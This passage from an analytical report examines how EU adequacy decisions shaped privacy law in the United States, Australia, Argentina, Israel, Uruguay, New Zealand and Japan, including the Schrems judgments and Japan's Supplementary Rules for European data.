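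The fourth step is the most open to dispute. The EU's legislators chose "adequate" over "equivalent", which a reader could take as permission for a visibly lower standard. The Court relied on the Charter, which became binding only in 2009, nine years after the Safe Harbor decision. All the decisions the Commission reviewed in 2024, including Canada's, also predate the Court's stricter reading.

By the same reasoning, the Commission had to examine a country's practice and periodically review its own findings. The Court added that judges would review adequacy decisions strictly and leave the Commission little discretion, because so many people's fundamental rights were at stake.

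Safe Harbor failed this test. The Court accepted that a country could use self-certification if it had a reliable way to detect and punish violations. But the Safe Harbor principles bound only companies, and US national security law took priority over them. The Commission's decision contained no finding that US law limited surveillance of European data, or that Europeans had any legal remedy. The FTC and the private dispute services could deal only with companies. The Court cited the Commission's own 2013 papers as confirmation that US authorities' access to the data had gone beyond what was strictly necessary.

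The judges also ruled that general access by public authorities to the content of communications violated the essence of the right to private life, and that a law giving people no way to seek a remedy violated the essence of the right to a court. If a country's law had either defect, an adequacy decision for that country would be invalid, however good its privacy rules for companies were.

The formal ground for the annulment was narrower: the Commission had never stated, with reasons, that the United States "ensures" adequate protection through its law or commitments. The Court therefore saw no need to examine the principles themselves. It also struck down a clause that let national regulators suspend transfers only in limited circumstances, because the Commission had no authority to reduce their powers. Fifteen years of evidence about lapsed certifications and missing policies thus played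 almost no part in the outcome.

### What changed in Washington, and why

The first reform of surveillance came before the judgment, on 17 January 2014, when President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28). It required intelligence agencies to make their collection "as tailored as feasible" and extended some protections to foreigners, but it gave nobody a right to sue. Agencies could still collect communications in bulk when they could not use an identifier for a specific target.

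PPD-28 was more a response to Snowden's disclosures than to the adequacy decision. The disclosures had angered both Americans and allied governments, and Obama needed to answer both. European opinion clearly mattered, since the Commission had criticised US surveillance seven weeks earlier and the directive created a contact point at the State Department for foreign governments with concerns. But nothing in the directive depended on Safe Harbor, and Obama might well have issued something similar without any adequacy decision. The USA Freedom Act of June 2015 was even more clearly a result of domestic politics. It ended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records inside the United States and did little for Europeans.

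The Judicial Redress Act, which Obama signed in February 2016, did result largely from EU pressure. The Privacy Act of 1974 had let only US citizens and permanent residents sue federal agencies over the handling of their records. The new Act extended some of those rights to citizens of countries that the Attorney General designates. EU negotiators had refused to conclude a separate agreement on sharing data between police forces without this change.

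Congress also required qualifying countries to permit commercial data transfers to the United States, a condition that served American companies. The Act was therefore part of a bargain, and Safe Harbor's collapse four months earlier gave the American side another reason to settle. The Act did little about the problem in Schrems's case, because agencies can exempt many intelligence and police records from the Privacy Act.

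The clearest product of the adequacy talks was Privacy Shield, which replaced Safe Harbor. The FTC recalled in a letter to the Commission that the EU and the United States had been working on improvements to Safe Harbor before the judgment, and they continued afterwards. The Commission adopted its new adequacy decision in July 2016. Companies still certified themselves, and the FTC promised to give priority to European referrals, pursue false claims of membership, monitor its existing orders and cooperate more closely with European regulators.

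The US government created the Privacy Shield Ombudsperson, a senior State Department official, to handle Europeans' complaints about US surveillance of their data. The Commission explained in its decision that some of the legal powers behind this surveillance gave Europeans no remedy, and that where a remedy existed, courts would reject claims from people who could not show that the surveillance had affected them. The Ombudsperson was supposed to fill this gap, and the Commission relied on written assurances from American officials that agencies would correct any violations. Congress had not changed the surveillance statutes in response to the judgment.

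### Schrems II: proportionality, redress and contracts

Facebook told the Irish regulator that it sent much of its data to the United States under standard contractual clauses, rather than relying on Safe Harbor alone. Schrems changed his complaint in December 2015 to cover these clauses. The regulator's new Commissioner came to doubt that they could protect people's data from the NSA, and she went to the High Court in May 2016. The High Court examined American law, with the US government taking part in the case, and sent eleven questions to the EU Court of Justice in May 2018.

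In *Facebook Ireland and Schrems* (Schrems II), decided on 16 July 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the Privacy Shield decision. This time the Commission had stated that the United States ensured adequate protection and had given its reasons, so the judges had to examine whether that finding was correct.

The judges first considered proportionality, the rule that public authorities may interfere with a right only as far as strictly necessary. Under EU law, the statute that permits the interference must set clear limits on it. The judges found that Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the basis for PRISM, set no such limits on the surveillance of foreigners abroad. A special US court approved whole programmes once a year but did not check whether agencies had properly chosen individual targets.

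The NSA also collected data from undersea Atlantic cables under Executive Order 12333, and no court reviewed that collection. The Commission had relied on PPD-28 to limit both kinds of surveillance. But the US government acknowledged to the judges that PPD-28 gave people no rights they could enforce in court. PPD-28 also permitted bulk collection without clear enough limits.

The second failing was inadequate redress. The Ombudsperson reported to the Secretary of State, part of the government whose surveillance she was supposed to check. Lynskey and colleagues explain that the Court found the office insufficiently independent and doubted that its decisions could bind the intelligence agencies. Such an administrative arrangement could not replace a court or an equivalent body. An executive order in 2022 set up a Data Protection Review Court to address this objection.

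The Court upheld standard contractual clauses, but made them much harder to use for transfers to the United States. A contract can't bind a foreign government, so exporters now have to check whether the recipient country's law prevents the recipient from keeping its promises. If it does, the exporter must add safeguards or stop sending the data, and a regulator must intervene if the exporter does neither. The Court reasoned that people should receive the same level of protection whichever legal tool a company uses.

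This made recognition more valuable, because without it American companies faced legal risk even with a signed contract. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend its data transfers within five months. Meta said it would appeal and planned to rely on the new adequacy decision, which followed in July.

### Does the Court hold others to a higher standard?

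Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, called the 2020 judgment a "gobsmacking mix of judicial imperialism and Eurocentric hypocrisy". Lynskey and colleagues report a more careful version of the same objection from the American academics Propp and Swire, who complained that the Court had measured American practice against an idealised standard in EU law. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so EU institutions do not scrutinise the French or German intelligence services as the Court scrutinised the American ones.

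The Irish High Court asked whether data protection abroad should be compared with EU law or with the national laws of the member states, and whether to include their national security practices. The Court of Justice chose the GDPR and the Charter. It explained that the treaty's national security clause applies only to member states, and that national law can't determine the meaning of EU law. The GDPR covers a company's decision to send data abroad because that decision is a commercial act, whatever a foreign agency later does with the data.

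That answers the legal question, but a better reply to the complaint about fairness is that European judges have also ruled against European surveillance. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down the EU's Data Retention Directive, which had required telecoms companies to store records of everyone's communications. In October 2020, three months after Schrems II, it ruled that EU law also applies when a member state orders telecoms companies to pass data to its intelligence services.

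Some of the asymmetry remains because EU law does not reach a member state's agency that taps a cable itself, without ordering a company to help. Such an agency answers to national courts and to the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body and has been more tolerant of bulk surveillance than the Court of Justice. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception lacked sufficient safeguards but did not rule out bulk interception as such. Propp and Swire are therefore right that the Court of Justice demanded from the United States a level of control that it can't impose on every European agency.

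The objection can also make adequacy decisions less effective at raising standards. American legislators who believe that European governments do the same things have less reason to accept the EU's demand on principle, and are more likely to look for the smallest concession that will keep data moving.

### Verdict on the United States up to 2020

American law changed, but much less than the two judgments required. Congress passed neither a general privacy law nor a statute limiting the surveillance of foreigners. Companies that joined Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield took on enforceable duties in handling European data, and the White House placed some limits on intelligence collection.

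Safe Harbor, Privacy Shield and the Ombudsperson existed only because the United States wanted an adequacy decision, and pressure from the Commission probably explains much of the rise in FTC cases after 2013. The Judicial Redress Act came mostly from the parallel talks on police data. PPD-28 was mainly a response to Snowden's disclosures, and the USA Freedom Act was mainly a result of domestic politics.

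The company rules reached only the lowest level, because they protected EU data but did not change the protection of Americans' data. Enforcement was also weak. The FTC took nine years to bring its first case and spent most of its effort on companies that falsely claimed to be members. PPD-28 went further because it applied to foreigners generally, but individuals could not enforce it.

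## 2001 to 2026: Argentina, Australia, Israel, Uruguay and New Zealand

While American companies were joining Safe Harbor, five other governments sought EU recognition of their national privacy laws. The Commission recognised four of them between 2003 and 2012. It has never adopted an adequacy decision on Australia, so Australia gives some idea of what a comparable country does without one.

The EU could influence these countries' laws both before and after an adequacy decision. A government might reform its law to obtain recognition, and the Commission could withhold approval until it was satisfied. After recognition, a government might reform to keep its status, but the Commission could then only threaten to withdraw it.

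### Australia, 2001: an assessment without a decision

Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 originally bound federal agencies but placed few limits on companies, apart from rules on consumer credit and tax file numbers. Parliament extended it to the private sector in December 2000, and the new rules took effect a year later. Companies had to follow either ten National Privacy Principles or an industry code that the Privacy Commissioner had approved as being at least as strict.

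EU recognition was one of the government's main aims. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *International privacy protection* identifies trade with Europe, which an adequacy finding would help, as a main driver of the Act. Berthold's paper on the Act reports that the Attorney-General told Parliament the Directive's restriction on transfers was a key factor. But the government would not give up much to get recognition. While the bill was still before Parliament, Greenleaf (2000) objected in *Private Sector Bill amendments ignore EU problems* that the latest changes did not address the points likely to trouble the EU.

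The European regulators gave their view in January 2001, the same month as their opinion on Canada. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 3/2001 on the level of protection of the Australian Privacy Amendment* (2001) welcomed the Act but raised a long list of objections. Australia has since dealt with three of the main ones:

| Objection in 2001 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less were exempt | Still exempt after the 2024 reform |
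| Employee records were exempt | Still exempt after the 2024 reform |
| Companies could reuse data for any purpose that a law "authorised" | Unchanged |
| Data in published sources lost most of its protection | Unchanged |
| Companies could tell people about a collection after the event | Unchanged |
| People could not refuse marketing if it was the original purpose of collection | Right to opt out since 2014 |
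| The Commissioner could not investigate when a company refused to let non-Australians see or correct their data | Changed in 2004 |
| Limits on sending data abroad protected only Australians | Changed in 2004 |

The small-business exemption was probably the most serious obstacle. The regulators found it too complicated for a European exporter to tell which firms it covered. The exporter would have to assume that any Australian recipient might be exempt, unless its name was on a register of small firms that had opted in. The Commission avoided the gaps in Canada's law by recognising only recipients subject to PIPEDA, but exporters would have struggled to apply a similar limit in Australia.

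The regulators overstated another objection. They wrote that the Act restricted the collection of sensitive data but, apart from health data, not its later use. However, the principles annexed to their own opinion did restrict later use. Without consent, a company could generally reuse sensitive data only for a purpose directly related to the original one, while other data required only a related purpose.

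The regulators concluded that Australian protection could be adequate if Australia added safeguards, for example through the industry codes, and encouraged the Commission to keep pressing for improvements. The Australian Parliament addressed two points with the Privacy Amendment Act 2004, which removed the nationality limits in the last two rows of the table. These changes mattered to Europeans and cost Australian firms little.

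The government also asked for a narrower finding covering only the airline passenger records its customs service wanted. The Article 29 Working Party gave a separate opinion on that request in 2004. The exemptions for small firms and employers remained in place, even though an official inquiry recommended in 2008 that Parliament remove both.

Later Australian reforms mostly had domestic causes. In 2022, after large data breaches at the telecoms company Optus and the health insurer Medibank, Parliament raised the maximum penalty for serious breaches to at least A$50 million. In October 2025 the Federal Court imposed the first civil penalty under the Privacy Act, ordering the pathology company Australian Clinical Labs to pay A$5.8 million.

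### Argentina, 2003: recognition with an unresolved doubt

Argentina's Congress passed its data protection law, Law 25.326, in October 2000. The 1994 constitution had already given people the right to go to court to see and correct records about themselves, a remedy known as habeas data. The new law added general duties for companies and public bodies. Its drafters borrowed heavily from Spain's data protection law, so European rules would probably have influenced the text even if the government had not wanted EU recognition.

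In 2002 the European data protection regulators supported an adequacy decision for Argentina but doubted that its supervisory authority was independent. The authority was part of the justice ministry, which appointed its director and could dismiss him. The regulators urged Argentina to change this, but the Commission adopted the decision in June 2003 without waiting for the change.

Fourteen years later, Decree 746 of 2017 made the Agency for Access to Public Information responsible for the law. In its January 2024 review, the European Commission wrote that the decree had significantly strengthened the regulator's independence and credited the agency's binding regulations with keeping the old law up to date.

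The adequacy decision probably played a small part at most. Congress had created the agency in September 2016 under a law on access to government information, three months before the Commission took on a standing duty to monitor Argentina. Officials may have had the coming GDPR in mind when they also made the agency responsible for data protection, but it was an obvious choice because the government had just set it up as an independent information agency.

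Argentine governments sent Congress bills to replace the data protection law in 2018 and 2023, but neither became law. In January 2024 the Commission recommended that Argentina write the agency's rules into legislation, and suggested using the 2023 bill to do so. The law's age is clearest in its cap on fines of 100,000 pesos, which was worth about US$35,000 when the Commission recognised Argentina and little more than US$100 by the 2024 review.

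### Israel, 2011: extra rights for European data

Israel passed its Protection of Privacy Law in 1981, fourteen years before the Directive. Israel's mission to the EU asked for an assessment. According to Lynskey and colleagues, European regulators sent a letter about reforms, and the Israeli authorities replied with an extensive report, which led to further questions.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 31 January 2011* (2011) relied partly on Israel's 2007 amendments, which added requirements for processing data and reorganised the regulator. It also relied on government decisions that followed the advice of an Israeli justice ministry committee on database law. The wish for EU recognition may have contributed to these reforms, but Israeli officials had their own plan for them.

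Israel's reforms to keep its status are easier to trace. The Commission planned to review the decision in 2020 but postponed the review, first because of the pandemic and then to wait for legal changes and clarifications from Israel, according to law.co.il's *EU Adequacy renews for Israel and 10 more countries* (2024). Computer Weekly's *European Commission ignores calls to reassess Israel data adequacy* reports that the Israeli justice ministry proposed new duties for holders of European data in November 2022, with the stated aim of retaining adequacy. An EU official said in Agence Europe's *European Commission announces extension of its adequacy decisions for transfer of data* that the Commission had asked for adjustments and that Israel had then adopted an implementing act.

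Israel published the regulations in May 2023, and the Commission renewed its adequacy finding eight months later. The regulations set duties on accuracy, retention and deletion, and require companies to tell people more about how they use European data. They also add ethnic origin and trade union membership to the categories of sensitive data.

If an Israeli company received customer records from its German subsidiary, the 2023 regulations allowed a German customer to ask the company to delete a record it no longer needed, but an Israeli customer could not. In January 2024 an expert told the Israeli business site CTech that European data now had more protection than Israeli citizens had.

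Since 1 January 2025 the regulations have also covered any other records in a database that contains European data, so the Israeli customer gains the same right if the company keeps both sets of records in one database. A company that stores European records separately can still give its Israeli customers weaker protection.

In 2024 the Commission recommended that Israel put its newer protections into statute, and pointed to a bill then before the Knesset, Israel's parliament. The Knesset adopted it that August as Amendment 13 to the 1981 law, and it took effect in August 2025. The regulator can now impose fines that may reach millions of shekels, and some organisations must appoint a privacy officer. These changes protect everyone's data, but the amendment did not give Israelis the general right to deletion that the 2023 regulations contain.

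EU recognition was probably a smaller motive for Amendment 13 than for the regulations. The Commission had already renewed its finding when the Knesset voted, and the next review was not due until 2028. Israel also had a domestic reason to act, because its regulator had little power to punish companies under its 1981 privacy law.

Neither reform addresses the main objections to Israel's status, which concern the state. According to a letter from civil society groups, published in Statewatch's *EU-Israel data agreement rings alarm bells*, the Commission paused its review in 2023 because of concerns about data protection and the rule of law. Israel's government was then trying to limit the powers of the courts. Eran Toch, a senior member of Israel's Privacy Protection Council, resigned that July, concerned that Israel could lose its status.

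The Commission found in its review that Israeli law limits government access to personal data and provides oversight and redress. It also welcomed a government resolution consolidating the regulator's independence. *Israel's Adequacy Decision*, by the Israeli law firm Shibolet, describes the resolution as binding, but a later government could replace it without the Knesset's approval. The civil society groups wrote again in June 2025, in a letter published by Statewatch (2025), because they still wanted answers about national security, onward transfers and other points.

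### Uruguay, 2012: a new law on the European model

Before 2008, Uruguay's data protection law dealt mainly with commercial and credit information. In August 2008 it adopted Law 18.331, a general data protection law with a new regulator. The government requested EU recognition in October, according to Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Finds Uruguay’s Data Protection Regime Adequate*.

The two-month gap suggests that the government had recognition in mind while preparing the law. The law's content supports this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 21 August 2012* (2012) describes the Uruguayan rules as largely based on the Directive. It also cites a 2009 decree on the regulator's powers, whose preamble called for bringing national law into line with the European model. Still, Uruguay could have copied the Directive for other reasons, since it was the most complete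 model available to a country with little data protection law of its own.

European regulators gave a favourable opinion in October 2010, and the Commission took almost two more years to adopt its decision.

Uruguay has kept following European law since then. In 2018, the year the GDPR took effect, it introduced impact assessments, data protection officers, breach notification and privacy by design, all also found in the GDPR. In 2020 it added protections for biometric data, such as fingerprints and facial images. The Commission praises these amendments in its review but gives no evidence that Uruguay made them to keep its adequacy status. The amendments protect all personal data the law covers, including that of Uruguayans. It is much less clear how well the regulator enforces them, because the review mentions its activities but doesn't describe any investigations or penalties.

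### New Zealand, 2012: one amendment to win recognition and another to keep it

New Zealand needed to change less. Its Privacy Act of 1993 already covered government and business, and paper files as well as computer records. Dalziel, a government minister, named two gaps in an August 2008 speech, *Privacy Issues Forum*. Foreigners living overseas could not ask to see their records, and nothing stopped a New Zealand company from passing data it had received from abroad to a country with no privacy law.

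Dalziel had first promised in 2003 to close these gaps. The New Zealand Parliament's *Privacy (Cross-border Information) Amendment Bill* (2009) removed the restriction on who could request records, let the Privacy Commissioner prohibit a transfer, and made it an offence to disobey. According to the bill's explanatory note, quoted in legal advice from the Ministry of Justice, the aim was to stop foreign data passing through New Zealand to places without adequate protection. The bill referred to the EU Directive by name.

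Parliament passed the bill in August 2010. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy amendment important for trade and consumer protection* (2010), Commissioner Marie Shroff said New Zealand needed the amendment "to satisfy the expectations of a major trading bloc, the European Union". The European regulators gave a favourable opinion seven months after the amendment took effect, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 19 December 2012* (2012) cites the Act as amended. The gap in the earlier law, the stated reason for the amendment and the result are all consistent with the EU having prompted the change.

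But the new power to block transfers did little for New Zealanders, because it covered data that arrived from abroad and was about to be sent out again. The journalist Stephen Bell reported, in an article reposted by PogoWasRight, that the Commissioner's office acknowledged remaining gaps in the protection of data from New Zealand. Even for foreign data, the Commissioner expected to use the power only in exceptional circumstances, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *New powers to block re-export of personal information*.

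SCL's *Article 29 Working Party* reports that the European regulators also asked for stronger rules on direct marketing and close oversight of transfers abroad. The Privacy Act 2020 addressed transfers through a new principle 12, which restricts the disclosure of anyone's data to recipients abroad. New Zealanders therefore received general protection ten years after foreigners got theirs. The Act also let the Commissioner order organisations to comply and required them to report serious breaches.

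The European Commission counts New Zealand's Privacy Act 2020 among the reforms that countries made partly to keep their adequacy status. However, New Zealand's Law Commission had recommended replacing the 1993 Act in 2011, before the European Commission recognised the country. Adequacy was probably one of several reasons for the reform.

The link to adequacy is much closer for New Zealand's latest change. The 1993 and 2020 Acts required organisations to notify people when collecting data from them directly, but not when obtaining it from someone else. A new principle, 3A, closed this gap on 1 May 2026. The minister who moved the third reading of the New Zealand Parliament's *Privacy Amendment Bill* (2025) said in the debate that the EU's first review had identified the gap. She also called the bill "the missing piece of the puzzle" for keeping adequacy.

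Some businesses resisted. A data lawyer at DLA Piper warned of "incredibly difficult, expensive mechanisms" and of people tiring of constant notices, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. According to Cabinet papers, however, losing adequacy would mean more onerous safeguards for firms that deal with Europe. The government gave organisations a year to prepare instead of the planned six months, and Parliament added an exception for archives. The duty still applied to everyone's data, although a rule covering only EU data would have been cheaper for most businesses.

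Australia, which the EU has not recognised as adequate, already had this duty. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* points to it in current Australian law, and it was among the principles that the European regulators examined in 2001. For about 25 years, then, Australia gave people better notice of indirect collection than the recognised country did.

Other gaps remain in New Zealand's law. It has no special category of sensitive data, although European regulators raised this before recognition. In 2024, the Commission accepted that the sensitivity of data affects how some of the law's principles apply, and that people can obtain deletion only indirectly (MinterEllisonRuddWatts, *New Zealand maintains ‘adequacy’ status under the GDPR*).

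The maximum fine under the Act is NZ$10,000. Opland, in *Consumer Protection Law in New Zealand*, calls the transparency reforms "superficial" because people harmed by data misuse still struggle to obtain a remedy. They may have to show significant humiliation or loss of dignity. The criticism of the remedies is fair, but it undervalues principle 3A, since people can't complain about data collection they don't know about.

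New Zealand also gives some evidence that recognition can discourage a government from weakening its law. The privacy regulator has reported to the Commission about twice a year since December 2015. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Periodic Update Report on Developments in Data Protection Law in New Zealand* (2025), the twenty-second, says that protection "has not been diminished". A government planning to loosen the law would know that its own regulator would tell the Commission. It is not known whether any minister has dropped a proposal for that reason.

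### Comparison and verdicts

The table separates reforms by purpose and gives the strength of the evidence that recognition was a reason for each.

| Country | Reforms before a decision | Reforms after a decision | Whom they protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Private-sector law of 2000 (strong); nationality limits removed in 2004 (moderate) | No decision to keep | Everyone, but with broad exemptions for small firms and employers |
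| Argentina | Law of 2000 (weak) | New regulator in 2017 (weak) | Everyone |
| Israel | Amendments of 2007 (moderate) | Regulations of 2023 (strong); Amendment 13 (moderate) | Regulations: European data and, since 2025, other data stored with it. Amendments: everyone |
| Uruguay | Law of 2008 and decree of 2009 (strong) | Amendments of 2018 and 2020 (weak) | Everyone |
| New Zealand | Amendment of 2010 (strong) | Privacy Act 2020 (moderate); principle 3A (strong) | Transfer rule of 2010: foreign data. Later reforms: everyone |

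All five countries changed their laws. In Uruguay, the prospect of EU recognition was probably a main reason for passing a general privacy law, and in Australia it was one of the main reasons for extending an existing law to companies. In New Zealand, it led to two specific amendments to a law that was already broad. Israel's 2023 regulations would almost certainly not exist without the adequacy decision. Argentina would probably have passed much the same law anyway.

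Governments mostly made changes for Europe that domestic businesses could easily accommodate, such as giving rights to foreigners or limiting the re-export of foreign data. The main exception is New Zealand's Principle 3A, which puts a new duty on organisations throughout the country. The prospect of recognition was not enough to secure changes Europe requested when they threatened something many firms valued, such as Australia's small-business exemption.

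Argentina, Uruguay and New Zealand reach the middle level, with laws that protect everyone's data but weak or poorly documented enforcement. Israel's 2023 regulations began at the lowest level and have moved part of the way up. Its Amendment 13 is at the middle level but is too recent to judge in practice. Australia's law exempts many small firms, but its penalties for the companies it covers are the heaviest of the five countries, and a court has begun to impose them.

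## 2015 to 2026: Japan and the rules written for European data

Japan's privacy regulator wrote extra rules for European data five years before Israel adopted similar regulations. These rules allowed the European Commission to recognise Japan's data protection as adequate in January 2019, its first such decision under the GDPR.

Japan already had a general privacy law for businesses, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), which its parliament, the Diet, passed in 2003. The original Act covered only businesses that handled data on more than 5,000 people, and Japan had no dedicated privacy regulator (Recording Law, *Japan Data Privacy Laws*, 2026). Each ministry supervised the companies in its own sector.

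### The reform of 2015

The Diet overhauled the Act in September 2015. The changes, which took effect in May 2017, removed the size threshold, created a category of sensitive data, restricted transfers abroad and gave people rights they could enforce in court. Supervision moved from the ministries to a new independent regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC). The prime minister appoints its chair and eight commissioners with the consent of both houses, and can dismiss them only on a few grounds, such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence.

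A government seeking EU recognition would have needed to make most of these changes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.1.2019* (2019) credits the reform with bringing the Japanese system closer to the European one. But the Commission did not name Japan as a priority for talks until January 2017, sixteen months after the Diet passed the reform.

The reform also had domestic causes. In 2014 an engineer sold the records of millions of customers of Benesse, an education company, to data brokers, so the reformed Act required companies to record whom they received personal data from and whom they gave it to. Japanese businesses also wanted to use large datasets more freely, so the Diet created a category of anonymised data that was exempt from most of the Act's duties. The category included some data that EU law still treats as personal, a gap that a government drafting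 mainly to win EU recognition would probably have avoided. Recognition was probably one aim of the 2015 reform, but not the main one.

### Five rules for data from Europe

Several differences between the two laws remained after the Commission's talks with Japan. On 12 June 2018 the Japanese cabinet gave the PPC the power to bridge such differences, and three days later the PPC adopted five Supplementary Rules, which did not need a vote in the Diet. The rules bind companies in the same way as the Act, and the PPC and the courts can enforce them, but they cover only data sent from the EU under the adequacy decision.

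A Japanese company generally needs consent to acquire sensitive data. It also can't share such data on an opt-out basis, that is, by announcing the plan and going ahead unless the person objects. The Act's list of sensitive data includes race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal record and having been the victim of a crime. For EU data, the Supplementary Rules add sex life, sexual orientation and trade union membership.

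Japanese law gave people the right to see, correct or stop the use of their data only if the company meant to keep it for more than six months. The PPC explained the exemption as an incentive to delete data quickly. For data from the EU, people had these rights however briefly the company planned to keep it.

A company in Japan that received data from another company could choose its own purpose for using it, although the person concerned generally had to agree to the transfer. But EU data can be used only for the purpose for which the European sender transferred it, and this limit applies to every later recipient in Japan unless the person consents to a change.

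Japanese law required consent for sending personal data abroad but did not specify what the company had to tell the person. Companies could also send data without consent, for example by relying on certification under the Cross Border Privacy Rules, a scheme of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). To send EU data onward from Japan, a company must name the destination country when it asks for consent. Without consent, it can generally send the data only to a country that Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) has recognised or to a recipient bound by a contract or group rules, and an APEC certificate is not enough.

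In Japan, a company could treat data as anonymised while keeping the information needed to identify people again, as long as it kept that information secure. If the data came from the EU, the company must destroy that information.

The Supplementary Rules also make it easier for the PPC to enforce protections for EU data. The PPC normally had to recommend a remedy first, and could issue a binding order only if the company ignored the recommendation and serious harm was imminent. When the case involves EU data, the PPC treats an unjustified refusal to follow the recommendation as imminent serious harm, so it can then issue an order.

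### One customer in Lyon and one in Osaka

Suppose a Tokyo travel company holds two booking records. It collected one from a customer in Osaka and received the other from its French subsidiary, which had collected it from a customer in Lyon. Both records show union membership because both customers booked through a trade union discount.

| What the company does | Osaka customer in 2019 | Lyon customer | Osaka customer in December 2026 |
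|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to delete the record after four months | No right to see or correct it | Can see and correct it | Can see and correct it |
| Offers the record, including union membership, to an advertiser | Company may go ahead unless she objects | Needs her consent | As in 2019 |
| Passes the record to a hotel chain in Japan | Chain may choose a new purpose | Chain must keep to the original purpose unless she consents | As in 2019 |
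| Sends the record to a US processor with an APEC certificate | Certificate is enough | Needs a binding contract or her informed consent | As in 2019 |
| Removes the names but keeps the key | Counts as anonymised | Still counts as personal data | As in 2019 |

The customers' nationality makes no difference. A Japanese citizen living in Lyon gets the stronger protection, and a French tourist who books at the company's Osaka office gets the weaker one. If the Tokyo company sold directly to people in Lyon, the GDPR itself would apply to it and the Supplementary Rules would matter much less.

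A company can either keep track of which records came from Europe for as long as it holds them, for example by tagging them or storing them in a separate database, or apply the stricter rules to everyone. The PPC interviewed businesses and their associations and found both approaches, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2023). Some Japanese customers therefore benefit from the stricter rules through company policy, but the Commission gives no figures, and a company can change its policy at any time.

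### The mutual decisions of January 2019

The Commission adopted its adequacy decision on Japan on 23 January 2019, and Japan adopted an equivalent decision for data sent to the EU. Japanese companies could then send data to Europe without asking each person's consent. This was the first mutual adequacy arrangement, and it was adopted a few days before a trade agreement between the EU and Japan took effect.

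The Commission's decision covers only businesses subject to the Act's main duties. It excludes ministries and other public bodies, as well as the press, universities, religious groups and political parties when they use data for their core activities.

On government access to data, the Commission relied partly on written assurances from Japanese officials. They stated that no law allowed them to demand data for national security outside a criminal investigation, so intelligence bodies had to ask companies for voluntary cooperation. Japan also set up a complaints procedure for people whose data comes from the EU. The PPC receives the complaints, and the authority concerned must cooperate and correct any violation under the PPC's supervision.

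### Did the Commission lower the standard?

The European Data Protection Board had reservations about this design. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2018 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2018) welcomed the Supplementary Rules but questioned whether Japanese companies would comply in practice and whether the PPC could enforce two sets of rules. It also observed that:

- people could not clearly withdraw consent once they had given it
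- the PPC's helpline worked only in Japanese
- companies had to keep records of where data came from for no more than three years
- Japan could later recognise another country by comparing it with the Act alone, so that EU data sent there would lose the extra protection.

The Commission changed its draft twice during these discussions. The PPC confirmed that companies must keep track of a record's European origin for as long as the Supplementary Rules require it. The Commission committed to suspending the decision if data was no longer protected after onward transfer. It also accepted the Board's request for a review after two years instead of four.

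Graham Greenleaf went further than the Board and argued that the Commission had applied too low a standard in granting Japan adequacy. Some of the Commission's reasoning supports him. The Act had no general rule on decisions made entirely by computer, and the Commission did not ask for one, reasoning that the European company sending the data would usually make such decisions itself, under the GDPR. The Act also lacked a right to refuse direct marketing, and the Commission similarly relied on the sender's duties and the purpose rule.

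The Commission answers such criticism by saying that adequacy "does not require a point-to-point replication of Union rules" and that the Supplementary Rules close the important gaps for the data the decision covers. This is a good answer on the content of the rules, since Article 45 is meant to protect transferred data.

Enforcement is a weaker point, because the Court of Justice requires protection to work in practice. When the Commission adopted the decision, a company that disobeyed a PPC order faced a fine of up to 300,000 yen, a little over €2,000. A company that broke the Act but stopped when the PPC ordered it to would usually pay no fine.

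### Which rules became general law

The Diet amended the Act again in June 2020, effective April 2022. The amendment abolished the six-month exemption for everyone, so the PPC withdrew the Supplementary Rule on retained data. It also required companies to name the destination country and describe its privacy law before asking anyone's consent to a transfer abroad, which is more than the Supplementary Rule on transfers had explicitly required for EU data.

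Other changes had no equivalent in the Supplementary Rules. Companies must report serious data breaches to the PPC and the people affected, and may not use data in ways that encourage unlawful or unjust acts. People can ask a company to stop using data it no longer needs. Under the PPC's guidelines, the new rights also cover a person who keeps receiving marketing after asking for it to stop. The maximum fine for a company that disobeys an order rose to 100 million yen, about €770,000 at the time.

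A further amendment in May 2021 merged the separate laws for businesses and national public bodies. The PPC became the only supervisor for both, and its staff grew by about 50, to around 200. It can inspect ministries and make recommendations to them, but can't give them orders.

The Commission presents the end of the six-month exemption as proof that its decision "contributed to further convergence". The sequence supports this up to a point, since Japan extended to everyone a rule it had first written for Europeans. However, the EU did not need the change, because its own data already had the protection. The 2020 amendment also came out of the PPC's three-yearly review of the Act, shortly after a domestic scandal in which the job site Rikunabi sold employers predictions about which students would turn down offers. The Supplementary Rules probably provided a tested model, and businesses that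 had to keep European records separate had a reason to prefer a single rule.

The amendment also loosened the law. It created a category of pseudonymised data, which a company has stripped of identifying details but can still link to people using other information. A company can use such data for new purposes without consent, and people lose their rights to see and correct it. According to the PPC, the Diet essentially meant this for statistics, but it did not write that into the Act.

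The Commission raised the point, and in March 2023 the PPC wrote a new Supplementary Rule. Companies may use pseudonymised EU data only to produce statistics, and may not use the results to make decisions about individuals. Japanese residents did not get the same written limit. Japan had removed one Supplementary Rule and added another, so it still had five.

### The argument over EU-data-only rules

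Supporters of this arrangement can point to its speed. The PPC closed the gaps in a few days once it had the power, while Canada has tried for years to pass a new statute without success. The rules also leave Japan's parliament free to decide how to protect Japanese residents. They can serve as a trial for general law, as the end of the six-month exemption suggests. South Korea later moved most of its own rules of this kind into general law.

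Rules that apply only to EU data also remove much of the pressure that recognition puts on a government not to weaken its law, a drawback the EDPB did not discuss in its summary of concerns. When Japan relaxed its rules for pseudonymised data, it kept its recognition by exempting EU data from part of the change. A government in that position can keep loosening the law for its own residents as long as it exempts EU data each time.

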